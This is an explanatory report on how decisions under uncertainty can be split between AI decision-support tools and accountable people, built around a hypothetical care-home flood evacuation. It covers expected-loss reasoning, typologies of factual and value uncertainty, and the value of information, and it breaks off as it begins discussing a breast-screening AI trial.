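# Dividing decision-making under uncertainty between AI tools and accountable people

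## What is decision support, and what does it mean to answer for a decision?

Decision support is information, analysis or advice given to someone who still makes the decision themselves. A weather service provides it when it tells a mayor the odds of a storm, and software has provided it for decades. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes decision support systems as programs that aim to make decisions better and faster, either by simplifying the range of choices or by generating possible solutions, and that give non-experts access to expert knowledge. An AI decision-support tool is an AI system that gives forecasts, assessments, options or recommendations to the person making the decision. An accountable person is someone who has the authority to make a decision, can be required to explain it, and bears its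 consequences.

Dividing the work between the two presupposes that a decision comes apart into pieces, some of which a machine could hand over.

### The parts of a decision

*Decision Theory* (Hansson, 1994) sets out a version of the standard way to break a decision into parts. The decision-maker has a set of options and faces facts outside her control, such as whether it rains, which decision theorists group into "states of nature". Each pairing of an option with a state produces an outcome. To choose, she needs a value for each outcome and some information about which state will occur, usually a probability.

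Research on people working with AI describes decisions in much the same way. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a decision problem by a state of the world, a decision, and a payoff function that scores the decision once the state is known.

This picture leaves out authority, which matters a great deal in practice. Hansson reports that Mintzberg and colleagues, who studied 25 decision processes in the 1970s, ended their model with an authorization step, in which someone higher up approves the chosen solution. But the rules don't always determine who actually decides. *Evacuation or Shelter in Place in Assisted Living* (Peterson, June and colleagues, 2020) covers assisted-living homes in 16 Florida counties as Hurricane Dorian approached in 2019. Of the 66 homes under mandatory evacuation orders, 12 stayed put, while 17 of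 the 603 homes under no order evacuated.

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a care home with 100 residents faces a possible flood. Evacuating would lead to an expected 2 deaths among frail residents, whether or not the flood comes. Staying would lead to 10 deaths if the flood comes and none if it does not.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Evacuate** | 2 expected deaths | 2 expected deaths |
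| **Stay** | 10 deaths | 0 deaths |

The rows are the options, the columns are the states, and the cells hold the consequences. The manager still needs the probability of a flood, a judgment of how bad each consequence is, and the authority to order the buses.

### The expected-loss rule

Write $L(a,s)$ for the loss when the manager takes option $a$ and state $s$ obtains, and $P(s)$ for the probability of that state. The expected loss of an option is

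$$EL(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s)$$

In words: for each option, multiply the loss in every state by the probability of that state and add up the results. Then take the option with the smallest total. (Hansson states the rule for utilities, where more is better, so his decision-maker looks for the largest.)

Let $p$ be the probability of a flood. Staying has an expected loss of $10p + 0(1-p) = 10p$ deaths, and evacuating has an expected loss of 2. Under the rule, the residents therefore evacuate when $10p > 2$, or $p > 0.2$. At a flood probability of 10%, the expected loss from staying is 1 death, so they stay. At 30%, it is 3 deaths, so they evacuate.

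Forecasters use the same rule in a shorter form. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, a newsletter article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Palmer and Richardson (2014) describe a user who can pay a cost $C$ to avoid a loss $L$. The user should act when the forecast probability exceeds $C/L$, here 2/10. One of their examples is a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city. They acknowledge that the loss would include human suffering, and that the method has to assume someone can put a number on it.

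That assumption brings values into the calculation. The probability $p$ is a claim about the world, and so are the 2 and the 10, even though nobody will ever observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The value judgments are easier to miss because they barely show in the arithmetic. The table counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to a broken hip or three months in an unfamiliar building. It also treats a death on the evacuation bus as exactly as bad as a death in the flood.

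Suppose the manager thinks that a death caused by her own order is one and a half times as bad as a death from the river. The loss from evacuating then rises to 3, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Given a forecast of 25%, she keeps the residents where they are, while a colleague who has the same forecast and mortality estimates but weighs all deaths equally moves them out. Neither has made an arithmetic error, and they could not decide whose weighting to use just by estimating the death tolls more precisely.

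People's thresholds seem to shift with what is at stake. At a live event that Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2020) describe, participants generally needed a lower forecast probability to leave a campsite than to go to the beach. ECMWF treats such thresholds as approximations of people's "cost/loss ratios of feelings", which no weather model contains.

Choosing to minimise the expected number of deaths is a further judgment. Hansson's defence of this rule rests on repetition. If compulsory seat belts mean 300 expected road deaths a year and optional ones mean 400, then chance evens out over many accidents and the first policy will almost surely save about 100 lives. There is no such assurance for a single rare event. Hansson compares a 0.001 chance of killing 50 people with a 0.1 chance of killing one. The first has the lower expected toll (0.05 against 0.1), but he sees no compelling reason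 to prefer it if the choice stands alone. The long-run argument is therefore weaker for a manager with one building and one flood than for a regulator who sets one policy for a thousand care homes.

Hansson also objects that the expected-loss rule ignores who bears the loss. In his example, gas is leaking in a factory. Sending in the only competent repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance. The rule favours sending the repairman because that means 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10. Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse because of what it would do to that one man. The care home decision raises a milder version of the problem, since the two expected deaths from evacuation would fall on the frailest residents and the expected-loss calculation doesn't account for that.

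### How solid are the numbers?

The example's figures are made up, but nursing homes near the Fukushima nuclear plant faced a similar dilemma. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, followed 715 residents of five homes in the city of Minamisoma. Mortality after the disaster was 2.68 times its earlier level (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). Hazard ratios, which compare death rates after the earthquake with those before it, varied widely between homes, from 0.77 (no detectable rise) to 2.88. All the homes evacuated, so the study had no comparison group and could not separate the harm of the move from the stress of the earthquake or poor care at the destination.

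American hurricanes do allow a comparison between evacuating and staying. According to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, earlier research on Katrina and three other storms found that nursing-home residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who sheltered in place. But staying can also be deadly, as it was for twelve residents of one Florida home after Hurricane Irma in 2017, when the building lost power to its air conditioning and the heat rose to dangerous levels.

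The 2 in the table is an estimate with a wide margin of error, so the threshold is uncertain too. If evacuation would cause one death, the manager should evacuate when the chance of a flood is above 10%, but if it would cause four, she should wait until the chance reaches 40%. A tool that improved only the flood forecast would not reduce this uncertainty.

### Risk, ambiguity and deeper uncertainty

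The rule also needs a value of $p$, and she may not have one. The terms for this vary between authors. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish three situations. Under risk, the decision-maker knows all the possible future states and their consequences and is in effect taking a gamble at known odds. Under ambiguity the probabilities are unknown, though in principle someone could find them out. What they call simply "uncertainty", and what is clearer as deeper uncertainty, is the case in which the states and consequences, or even the full present situation, are neither known nor knowable. (Hansson uses "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities and "ignorance" for none at all.)

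A manager on a well-studied river with a good forecasting record is deciding under something close to risk. Ambiguity is more common, but it often doesn't prevent a decision. If her sources put the flood probability between 30% and 60%, she evacuates, because the whole range is above the 20% threshold. If they put it between 10% and 40%, she can't decide using the rule alone until somebody narrows the range or she adopts another principle for choosing.

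Not knowing which outcomes are possible is a more serious problem than not knowing their probabilities. The storm affected only the air conditioning at the Florida home where twelve people died. A table with columns for "storm damages the building" and "no damage" would have put the home in the harmless column. Refining the probabilities can't fix a table that lacks the relevant state, so Benk and Sokol confine expected-utility reasoning to "small-world" problems, whose states and options someone can list. But even with a complete table and an agreed forecast, the two managers with different weightings still give opposite orders. For the care home, then, Benk and Sokol go too far in endorsing the view that a decision is nearly trivial once the problem's structure and states are given.

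### Chance and missing knowledge

Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, like the next roll of a die, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. On the usual account, which *Machine Learning* (2025) summarises, more information can reduce only the epistemic kind.

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) describe an AI model that predicts breast cancer from test results. The test is imperfect, and collecting more results from it will not reduce the uncertainty this causes, which is called aleatoric. If the training data contain few young women, the model's predictions for young patients will also be uncertain, but more data would reduce that uncertainty. For the care home, it is a matter of chance, for practical purposes, whether a band of rain stalls over the valley, but a person with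 a measuring staff can find out in an hour whether the ground floor stands above the level of the last flood.

The distinction is not a reliable guide to whether the manager should make another phone call, although that is its practical appeal. Bhatt and colleagues note that switching to a more reliable clinical test can reduce the supposedly irreducible part. Supposedly reducible uncertainty can also be impossible to reduce in time. A culvert under the access road may already have collapsed, which is a matter of fact, but nobody can inspect it under two metres of water before morning. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the idea that epistemic uncertainty and reducible uncertainty are the same, and cites earlier critics who treat an uncertainty's source and its reducibility as separate questions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further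 and finds the whole scheme contradictory as machine-learning researchers use it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that widely used methods of measuring uncertainty don't fully account for bias, so they overstate the aleatoric part and understate the epistemic part. A tool with that fault would attribute to chance something that the manager could have found out. For someone with a deadline, the useful category is reducible uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that they could lessen with information or analysis obtainable in time.

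### Forecast, recommendation, decision

A forecast gives the probability of an event. ECMWF now runs a machine-learning weather model, the AIFS, alongside its conventional one, and its *Forecaster User Guide* includes guidance on both. A flood service can use such rainfall forecasts to work out $p$, the probability of flooding. A forecast of a "30% chance of flooding" contains no instruction, and people can later check many such forecasts against what the river did.

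Recommending an option requires values. *DeLLMa* (2024) presents a tool that guides a large language model through four steps: list the possible states, forecast how likely each is, elicit the user's utilities, and pick the option with the highest expected utility. The last step cannot be done without the utilities from the third. A tool that recommends evacuation without drawing on the manager's own values is using values from somewhere else, perhaps from its developers or its training data, and she may not know what they are.

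Some tools keep forecasts and advice separate. *Augur* (2026) describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes. It returns a recommended action, a numerical forecast and a set of evidence as separate items, so a user can accept the forecast and reject the advice. The recommended action always comes from a fixed menu of five (ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate), so the designers have already decided what counts as an option.

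A decision commits people and resources, as when a manager with the authority to do so orders the buses. The line between recommending and deciding can blur, though, even when the manager signs the order. Benk and Sokol point out that when a tool proposes a single answer and the user only accepts or rejects it, the AI effectively makes the choice.

### Answering for it

That signature matters in three ways. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to people who are entitled to ask and can impose consequences based on the answer, such as an inspector or the residents' families. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit, which depends on what she knew or should have found out and how much control she had. Legal liability is what the law can make a person or an organisation pay or suffer. It varies by country and can fall on a party that did nothing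 wrong, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence.

A person can be accountable for a decision without being to blame for the outcome or legally liable for it. Suppose the forecast gives a 5% chance of flooding, the manager keeps everyone in place, and a flood kills ten residents. She is accountable, so she will have to explain her decision to an inquiry. She may deserve no blame, because the expected number of deaths was 0.5 if the residents stayed and two if they were evacuated. The company that owns the building may still be liable if the law required it to build a flood barrier and it never did.

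SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, rates AI highly for standardised, data-heavy tasks of the kind that floods produce. It rates AI as not yet well suited to situations that involve moral choices or trade-offs. The care home's decision table contains both kinds of work. Which parts of the decision can a tool supply: the options, the states, the probabilities, the consequences, the values or the authority to choose?

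## What can a decision-maker be uncertain about?

A care-home manager might not know how likely a flood is, whether she may move residents who refuse to go, or whether she has the authority to order an evacuation. A better river model would help only with the first. Philosophers, policy researchers, emergency planners and doctors have each listed the kinds of uncertainty a decision can involve. Their lists all include uncertainty about facts but differ on most other kinds.

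### Hansson's four kinds

In the standard problems of decision theory, the options and possible outcomes are already listed. Hansson observes in *Uncertainty and Control* that real decisions usually start from much less well-defined problems. He calls such cases "great uncertainty", which he divided into four components in *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996).

Uncertainty of demarcation is doubt about what the options are. The care home's table listed two, evacuating and staying. Suppose the staff could also carry the ground-floor residents upstairs, causing 1 expected death from falls and strain whether or not the flood comes. This would cause fewer expected deaths than evacuating at every flood probability, and fewer than staying whenever $10p > 1$, or above 10%. The staff should therefore no longer use the 20% threshold to choose what to do. People can also disagree about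 how broad the problem is. Selling the building is not an option for tonight, but it is one if the question is whether a home for frail people should be beside this river at all.

A decision-maker faces uncertainty of consequences when they don't know what at least one option would lead to. The manager may have an excellent flood forecast but no idea what a night on a coach would do to a resident with advanced heart failure.

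Uncertainty of reliance is doubt about whether to trust information from other people, such as experts. Two flood services might give the manager probabilities of 15% and 45%, on opposite sides of her threshold. Or a retired lock-keeper might tell her that the water never reaches the road, and she would have to decide whether he counts as an expert. A forecast from an AI tool raises the same kind of doubt.

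Uncertainty of values arises when the decision-maker can't say precisely enough what matters. For example, a manager may be unable to tell whether a death on the evacuation bus is worse than one in the flood, or whether to go by her own view of that or the residents'. By contrast, the two managers who weighed deaths on the bus differently each had a definite weight in mind.

Hansson drew up the list through conceptual analysis, which he illustrated with environmental decisions. The number of types is not fixed, and Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi report in their *Introduction* (2022) to a journal issue on severe uncertainty that he has since identified eight major ones. The original four also do not obviously cover doubt about the rules of a decision, such as who has to approve it.

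### Why the doubt exists and what it concerns

*Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* (Dewulf and Biesbroek, 2018) includes rules in its scheme of uncertainties. It covers environmental governance, in which public bodies and private parties have to deal with one another, and classifies each uncertainty in two ways.

An uncertainty's "object" is what the doubt is about. Dewulf (2019), summarising the scheme on his blog, distinguishes substantive uncertainty (about the content of the decision), strategic uncertainty (about what other parties will do) and institutional uncertainty (about the "rules of the game"). An uncertainty's "nature" is why the doubt exists. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge. Ontological uncertainty comes from a system too complex for anyone to predict reliably, even with sufficient information (Tretter, 2025, *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems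 in political decision-making contexts*). Ambiguity comes from conflicting perspectives that people can't reconcile.

Three natures and three objects make nine types. The care home can illustrate each of them:

| | Epistemic | Ontological | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantive** | Nobody has measured how high the ground floor stands above the river | A band of rain may or may not stall over the valley | The doctor sees a problem of frailty, the fire officer a problem of drowning |
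| **Strategic** | The manager hasn't asked whether the bus company has drivers tonight | Families may panic and block the access road with their cars | The hospital regards taking in residents as a favour, the manager as its duty |
| **Institutional** | She hasn't read the county's emergency plan | The county may change its orders several times overnight | The plan says to "ensure safety", which the owner reads as permission to stay and the inspector as an order to leave |

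The manager can find out what the plan says in ten minutes by reading it, but rereading it won't settle what "ensure safety" requires if the owner and the inspector have incompatible ideas of safety.

A grid like this makes the nine types look more independent than they are. *Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects* (2018) notes that policy projects still mostly represent uncertainties as separate issues, and it explores how "not knowing enough" relates to "knowing differently". At the care home, the doctor and the fire officer can keep their separate views of the danger because the data on how residents cope with a move are poor. A good mortality study might bring their views closer together.

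### The two schemes applied to politics

Tretter uses both schemes to describe the uncertainty in political decisions, with the Covid-19 pandemic as his example. In Dewulf and Biesbroek's terms, he considers it mainly ontological and substantive, because modern societies are too complex and change too fast for politicians to predict what their decisions will do. He also allows for some epistemic and strategic elements. In Hansson's terms, he considers it uncertainty about consequences, possibly with elements of reliance and demarcation. He leaves out ambiguity and institutional uncertainty from Dewulf and Biesbroek's scheme, and uncertainty about values from Hansson's.

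The omission follows from Tretter's definition of uncertainty as a state of lacking knowledge that complicates decision-making. A minister who has all the facts but can't decide what to prioritise isn't uncertain in this sense. Yet Tretter mentions triage, the choice of which patients to treat first, among the ethical dilemmas of the pandemic. Even with a perfect forecast of who would survive on a ventilator, a hospital would still have to decide whether to favour the young. His classification is therefore weak evidence that politicians are seldom unsure about values, because his definition largely excludes that kind of doubt and he did not survey any decisions.

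His expectations of AI are also in tension with the definition of ontological uncertainty he adopts. On that definition, the uncertainty remains even when information is sufficient, yet he describes the promise that AI systems will mitigate "ontological-substantive" uncertainty by picking out the critical factors in a complex situation. If a tool can find those factors by analysing data, at least part of the uncertainty was epistemic.

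### Nuclear emergencies

Uncertainty about values is more established in emergency planning. *Different types of uncertainty in nuclear emergency management* (French, Haywood and colleagues, 2020) draws on a European research project about nuclear accidents and describes nine types of uncertainty in three groups.

A decision-maker's uncertainties fall into three groups. The first concerns the outside world and includes randomness (the weather), other people's behaviour (whether residents will take iodine tablets when told to) and missing knowledge (how much radiation has escaped). The second consists of errors that the analysis introduces, because someone has to choose a model and its settings, computers approximate, and no model fits reality perfectly. The third, which French and colleagues call internal uncertainties "about ourselves", includes unclear wording, uncertainty about values,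 and doubt about whether the analysis is good enough to act on.

The wording of even the simple flood table can be unclear. For example, "2 expected deaths" from evacuation may or may not include a resident who dies of pneumonia ten weeks later. More data won't settle this, because someone has to decide which deaths to count before collecting the data. French and colleagues recommend workshops in which a facilitator keeps asking participants what they mean by phrases such as "health effects".

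French and colleagues take a similar view of value uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how much money to spend on reducing people's exposure to radiation. They say it arises mainly because people have different priorities. After an accident, the authorities may want above all to keep radiation doses below a limit, while local people care at least as much about reviving the economy. French and colleagues consider it unhelpful to model such uncertainty and say people have to resolve it by deliberating.

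Calculation can still show whether they need to. Let $w$ be how bad the manager considers a death caused by her own order, relative to a death in the flood. Evacuating has a weighted loss of $2w$ and staying has a loss of $10p$, so she should evacuate when $w < 5p$. If the flood probability is 25%, the tipping point is $w = 1.25$, and she has to decide whether her own weight is above or below it. If the probability is 60%, the tipping point is 3. Anyone who thinks a death on the bus is less than three times as bad as a death in the flood would then evacuate, without having to settle the exact weight. French and colleagues recommend this kind of check, called sensitivity analysis, because precision is irrelevant when it doesn't affect the choice.

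They present the nine types as an overlapping and incomplete checklist. Their impression, which is not based on a count, is that most discussion has been about the outside world and some of the internal uncertainties, and much less about the errors that models introduce. Those errors matter for AI tools. For example, a flood forecast may reduce the manager's doubt about the river but leave her with a new doubt about the forecasting model.

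### Lists from medicine

Medical researchers have built some of their lists from doctors' own reports. Hamui-Sutton, Vives-Varela and colleagues (2015), in *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents*, asked trainee doctors in Mexico City to describe a recent unexpected event that had left them unsure how to deal with it. They obtained 129 usable incidents from 128 trainees. An older scheme with three types could not accommodate them all, so the researchers added two, systemic and ethical, and ended up with five:

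| Type | Definition | At the care home |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Lacking the theoretical information to guide action | A nurse doesn't know whether a resident on oxygen can travel |
| **Communicational** | Being unable to communicate well and reach a joint decision with the patient | A resident with dementia can't follow the discussion |
| **Conceptual** | Being unable to apply abstract knowledge to a concrete case | A nurse knows the guidance on moving frail people but can't tell what it means for this resident |
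| **Systemic** | Being unable to act properly for want of staff or equipment, or through ignoring or stepping outside the system's rules | The home has no vehicle that takes stretchers |
| **Ethical** | Being unable to act when someone's behaviour, attitudes or emotions clash with social, institutional or personal values | A son offers staff money to put his mother on the first bus |

These are all ways of being unable to act, and some have little to do with missing information. A home without stretcher vehicles still can't act, however much its manager knows. The ethical type is also narrower than its name suggests. It fits the son with the money better than it fits a conscientious nurse who can't decide between two good outcomes.

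Hamui-Sutton and colleagues then presented 45 typical situations to another 120 trainees and asked how they had handled the ones they had encountered. For every type of uncertainty, the most common response was to consult a senior doctor (49% overall). That figure doesn't show whether the trainees wanted the senior doctor's knowledge or authority. A manager at the top of her organisation might have nobody comparable to consult.

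Jack, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *What aspects of clinical uncertainty are addressed by published competencies*, reviewed 44 studies and identified six types of uncertainty. Five closely resemble the Mexican list, and the sixth, "patient presentation", covers conflicting information from the patient. They then compared the types with 30 published competencies for evidence-based medicine, which combines the best available research with clinical expertise and the patient's values. The competencies dealt widely with scientific and conceptual uncertainty. They gave limited attention to practical uncertainty, patient presentation and ethical uncertainty, even though the field's definition includes the patient's values. However, one author did all the matching, and actual teaching may differ from the published competencies.

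*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes a framework for clinical AI tools that respond to uncertainty with an action instead of just displaying a percentage. It traces a clinician's uncertainty to three sources: missing data that someone could still collect, the limits of medical science together with natural variation between patients, and the clinician's own inexperience. What the uncertainty means in practice depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether a mandatory protocol applies, and how much uncertainty the clinician tolerates.

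Five rules connect these to the tool's behaviour. Applied to the care home, they would work roughly as follows:

- If the tool is unsure and an input is missing, such as the height of the ground floor, it asks for that input.
- If nothing is missing and the uncertainty comes from natural variation, such as where the rain will fall, it tells the manager that more checks won't help.
- If the uncertainty multiplied by the severity of a mistake exceeds a safety threshold, it leaves the decision to a person.
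- If its advice conflicts with a mandatory county order, it withholds the advice, unless following the order looks dangerous enough to alert a supervisor.
- If it has river readings for only the past hour, it waits for more before judging the trend.

The formula for the severity rule is $U_{total} \times R_{clinical} > \tau_{safety}$. Zikos and colleagues suggest standard illness scores for the severity $R_{clinical}$ and want each hospital to calibrate its thresholds using its own records. A hospital can learn from its records how often a given threshold let a patient come to harm, but how much harm to accept in return for fewer interruptions is a value judgment that records can't settle. The framework's account of clinical uncertainty has no category for doubt about that judgment or about what the patient values. The framework is also a conceptual blueprint, and Zikos and colleagues do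 not offer its formulas as working measurements.

### Comparing the lists

Ongaro's (2022) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Uncertainty for uncertain decision makers*, provides a way to compare these lists. She goes through the elements of a standard decision problem and points out that a person can be uncertain about each of them.

Doubt about the available actions can concern feasibility or permissibility. A commuter who is late for a crucial meeting may wonder whether she can find a bicycle, or whether she may steal one. Doubt about utilities can arise because someone is unable to put an overall value on an outcome that is good in some ways and bad in others. Or she may know exactly how an outcome rates by each of two standards but not which standard to use. For example, a woman who is considering pregnancy may not know whether to judge motherhood by her present values or by those she would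 have as a mother. Doubt about the probabilities includes doubt about one's sources, which Ongaro links to Hansson's uncertainty of reliance.

Most rows in the table below come from these distinctions, and a seventh row covers responsibility. The comparison is original to this report. "Named" means the source explicitly mentions the uncertainty, "implied" means one of the source's broader categories could include it, and a dash means it has no evident place in the source's list.

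| Uncertainty about | Hansson | Dewulf and Biesbroek | French and colleagues | Hamui-Sutton and colleagues | Zikos and colleagues | Jack and colleagues | Ongaro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts and consequences** | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| **Options** | Named | Named | – | Implied | – | Implied | Named |
| **Reliance** | Named | Implied | Named | – | Named | Named | Named |
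| **Acceptable actions** | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named |
| **Desirable outcomes** | Implied | Implied | Named | – | – | Implied | Named |
| **Trade-offs** | Implied | Implied | Named | – | – | Implied | Named |
| **Responsibility** | – | Implied | Named | Implied | – | – | – |

Some entries are debatable, especially the choice between "implied" and a dash, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. All seven schemes list facts, but only those of French and colleagues and Ongaro list acceptable actions, desirable outcomes and trade-offs, the three rows that make up normative uncertainty. (Andreoletti and colleagues use that term more broadly, to include doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct, such as whether the manager should be minimising expected deaths at all.) Hansson's single category of values covers all three rows,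 which can hide a practical difference. A manager may be sure that fewer deaths are better but not know whether she may put a lucid resident on a bus against his will.

These schemes cover uncertainty about responsibility least well, probably because most of them describe the doubts of a decision-maker whose identity is taken for granted. French and colleagues mention responsibility in describing their internal uncertainties, but none of their nine types is devoted to it. Ongaro explicitly considers only the agent's perspective. In practice it may be unclear who that agent is. At the Florida homes that did not evacuate despite mandatory orders, somebody had in effect made a different decision from the county's.

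### Is a clash of values a lack of information?

How people classify differences in values affects what they expect of AI. In *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Reducing Uncertainty in Medicine*, Alli, Hossain and colleagues (2024) divide medical uncertainty into irreducible forms and reducible ones, which new knowledge can overcome. They count differing beliefs, values and preferences among clinicians as reducible. They suggest that AI could help with such disagreements by making recommendations that don't depend on any clinician's personal perspective.

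Others argue that the problem can lie in people's values rather than in missing information. Sahlin and colleagues, in *Value Uncertainty and Value Instability*, insist on taking seriously the possibility that two people agree on all the known facts and are still uncertain about their goals and values. French and colleagues likewise expect stakeholders' priorities to conflict even when nobody disputes the science.

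Alli and colleagues give the example of an 85-year-old woman who has a headache and a pulsating artery at her temple, but normal blood tests. She may have giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. One doctor gives her steroids, while another thinks the disease unlikely. Alli and colleagues list several possible reasons for the disagreement, including the lack of an agreed definition of the disease and the doctors' different tolerance for risk.

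Suppose both doctors have the same information and put the probability of disease at 15%, but one treats above 10% and the other above 30% because they weigh the harm of steroids against the risk of blindness differently. Another test might move the probability to 2% or 60%, and they would then agree about this patient, since neither would treat at 2% and both would at 60%. The test would not change either threshold, so they would disagree again about the next patient at 15%. More information can therefore resolve a disagreement about a particular case without reducing the difference in values behind it.

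Alli and colleagues also treat values together with bias. Their evidence is that ChatGPT identified skin conditions about equally well on lighter and darker skin, although there are known disparities in doctors' diagnoses. That evidence bears on bias. A doctor who overlooks a melanoma on dark skin has made a factual mistake that a more accurate tool could correct, but a doctor who is more wary of steroids than her colleague may have made no mistake. A tool's recommendation about steroids would still depend on somebody's threshold for using them, just as advice to evacuate depends on somebody's values.

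Ongaro's definition helps separate disagreement from uncertainty. On her account, a person is uncertain when she faces incompatible alternatives and has reasons for each, so the conflict is among her own reasons. Two doctors who argue about steroids may both be certain, and so may two care-home managers who give opposite orders on the same forecast. The regional director is uncertain if she has to set one policy for both homes and sees reasons for both positions.

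Ongaro calls a conflict between reasons "amenable" if better evidence or clearer thinking would resolve it, and "radical" if it would persist even under ideal conditions. Her example of a radical conflict is the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, in which readers have all the relevant facts and still can't agree. She argues that radical conflict is always possible where values are concerned, without claiming that every conflict about values is radical. Even if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers believe, she argues that nobody is likely to establish them before the decision is due.

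Part of the dispute is about the word "uncertainty". Ongaro reports that another philosopher, Makins, calls being torn between competing reasons "ambivalence" and reserves "uncertainty" for a lack of information. Ongaro uses "uncertainty" for both, because evidence also consists of reasons for and against a belief. Under either definition, new facts may not settle a conflict between values, so Alli and colleagues are wrong to treat differing values as reducible in general.

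Their suggestion that AI tools could help collect information about patients' values and preferences is easier to defend. The residents' preferences are facts, and the manager can reduce her uncertainty about them by asking. If 60 of the 100 residents tell her that they would rather risk the flood than leave, she has learned something important, but she still has to decide how much their preference should count against ten possible deaths.

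## How far do AI tools reduce uncertainty about facts, options and consequences?

Asking 100 residents what they want takes time that the manager could spend on other questions, such as whether the river will rise. Decision theorists define the value of information as the amount by which an answer lowers the expected loss from a decision. By this measure, even an accurate forecast has no value to her if it can't change what she does.

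### What a flood forecast is worth

Suppose the flood probability is 20%, exactly at the manager's threshold. Evacuating leads to 2 expected deaths, and so does staying ($10 \times 0.2 = 2$). Without more information, she can't reduce expected deaths below 2.

Now suppose she gets a perfect forecast before she has to decide. There is a 20% chance that it predicts a flood, in which case she evacuates at a cost of 2 expected deaths. There is an 80% chance that it predicts no flood, in which case everyone stays and nobody dies. Her expected loss is

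$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.4$$

The perfect forecast is therefore worth $2 - 0.4 = 1.6$ expected deaths. The other 0.4 remain because knowing about a flood doesn't make the bus journey any safer. In general, the value of perfect information is

$$\min_a \sum_s P(s)L(a,s) - \sum_s P(s)\min_a L(a,s)$$

The first term is the loss when she has to pick one option for all states, and the second is the loss when she can pick the best option for each state.

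Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose one gives an alarm before 90% of floods but also in 10% of dry cases, and the manager evacuates at every alarm.

| Case | Probability | Action | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flood, alarm** | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Evacuate | 2 | 0.36 |
| **Flood, no alarm** | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Stay | 10 | 0.20 |
| **Dry, alarm** | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Evacuate | 2 | 0.16 |
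| **Dry, no alarm** | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1 | | | **0.72** |

This forecast reduces expected deaths by $2 - 0.72 = 1.28$, which is 80% of the reduction a perfect forecast would achieve. Following it makes sense because an alarm raises the flood probability to $0.18/0.26$, or 69%, which is above her 20% threshold, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to $0.02/0.74$, or 2.7%, which is below it.

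The same forecast would be useless on a safer river. If the initial flood probability were 2%, the probability of a true alarm would be 1.8% and that of a false alarm 9.8%, so the chance of a flood after an alarm would be only 16%. The manager should keep everyone in place whether or not there is an alarm. With these error rates, the forecast is useful only if the initial probability is between about 2.7% and 69%. Above that range, she should evacuate even without an alarm.

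Information about consequences is also valuable. Suppose the flood probability is 20% and evacuation will cause either 1 death or 3, with equal probability. If a medical assessment could tell the manager which, she would evacuate in the first case (1 death) and stay in the second (2 expected deaths). That averages 1.5 expected deaths, 0.5 fewer than without the assessment. But if she already had a perfect flood forecast, the assessment would add nothing, because she would evacuate if a flood was coming and stay otherwise, whichever death toll was correct. The benefit of using two tools together is therefore not necessarily the sum of their separate benefits.

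### Weather and floods

A tool can improve a prediction without improving the decision or its outcome. If a better model raises the estimated probability of a flood from 60% to 80% on a night when the river does flood, the prediction is better, but an emergency manager who would have ordered an evacuation at 60% makes the same decision. If the better prediction does lead a manager to order an evacuation, residents benefit only if the buses arrive to take them out.

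Weather forecasters can check their predictions relatively easily because they soon see the outcome. SAPEA reports that AI models have forecast global weather, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, better than the best numerical models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. It describes this advantage as "up to 10 days", which most plausibly means forecasts made up to ten days ahead, not ten extra days of warning. One explanation is that machine-learning models can use statistical patterns that go beyond physical theory.

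Forecasting whether one building will flood takes more than a rainfall forecast. SAPEA lists flood warning among the uses of AI, but cautions that a system built for one river basin may fail in another because the hydrology, sensors or historical records differ. Comes, Adrot and Rizza (2017), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that a flood's impact, such as damage to infrastructure, is much harder to predict than the flood itself, partly because it depends on where people turn for help and how they support each other.

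The weather evidence that SAPEA cites is about predictions. It doesn't show that mayors or care-home managers who receive AI forecasts evacuate at better times, or that fewer people die as a result.

### Diagnosis

Medical researchers have tested decisions and outcomes more directly, by randomly assigning patients or clinicians to groups with or without a tool. One of the largest such trials, MASAI, assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, a tool scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the tool to help spot cancers.

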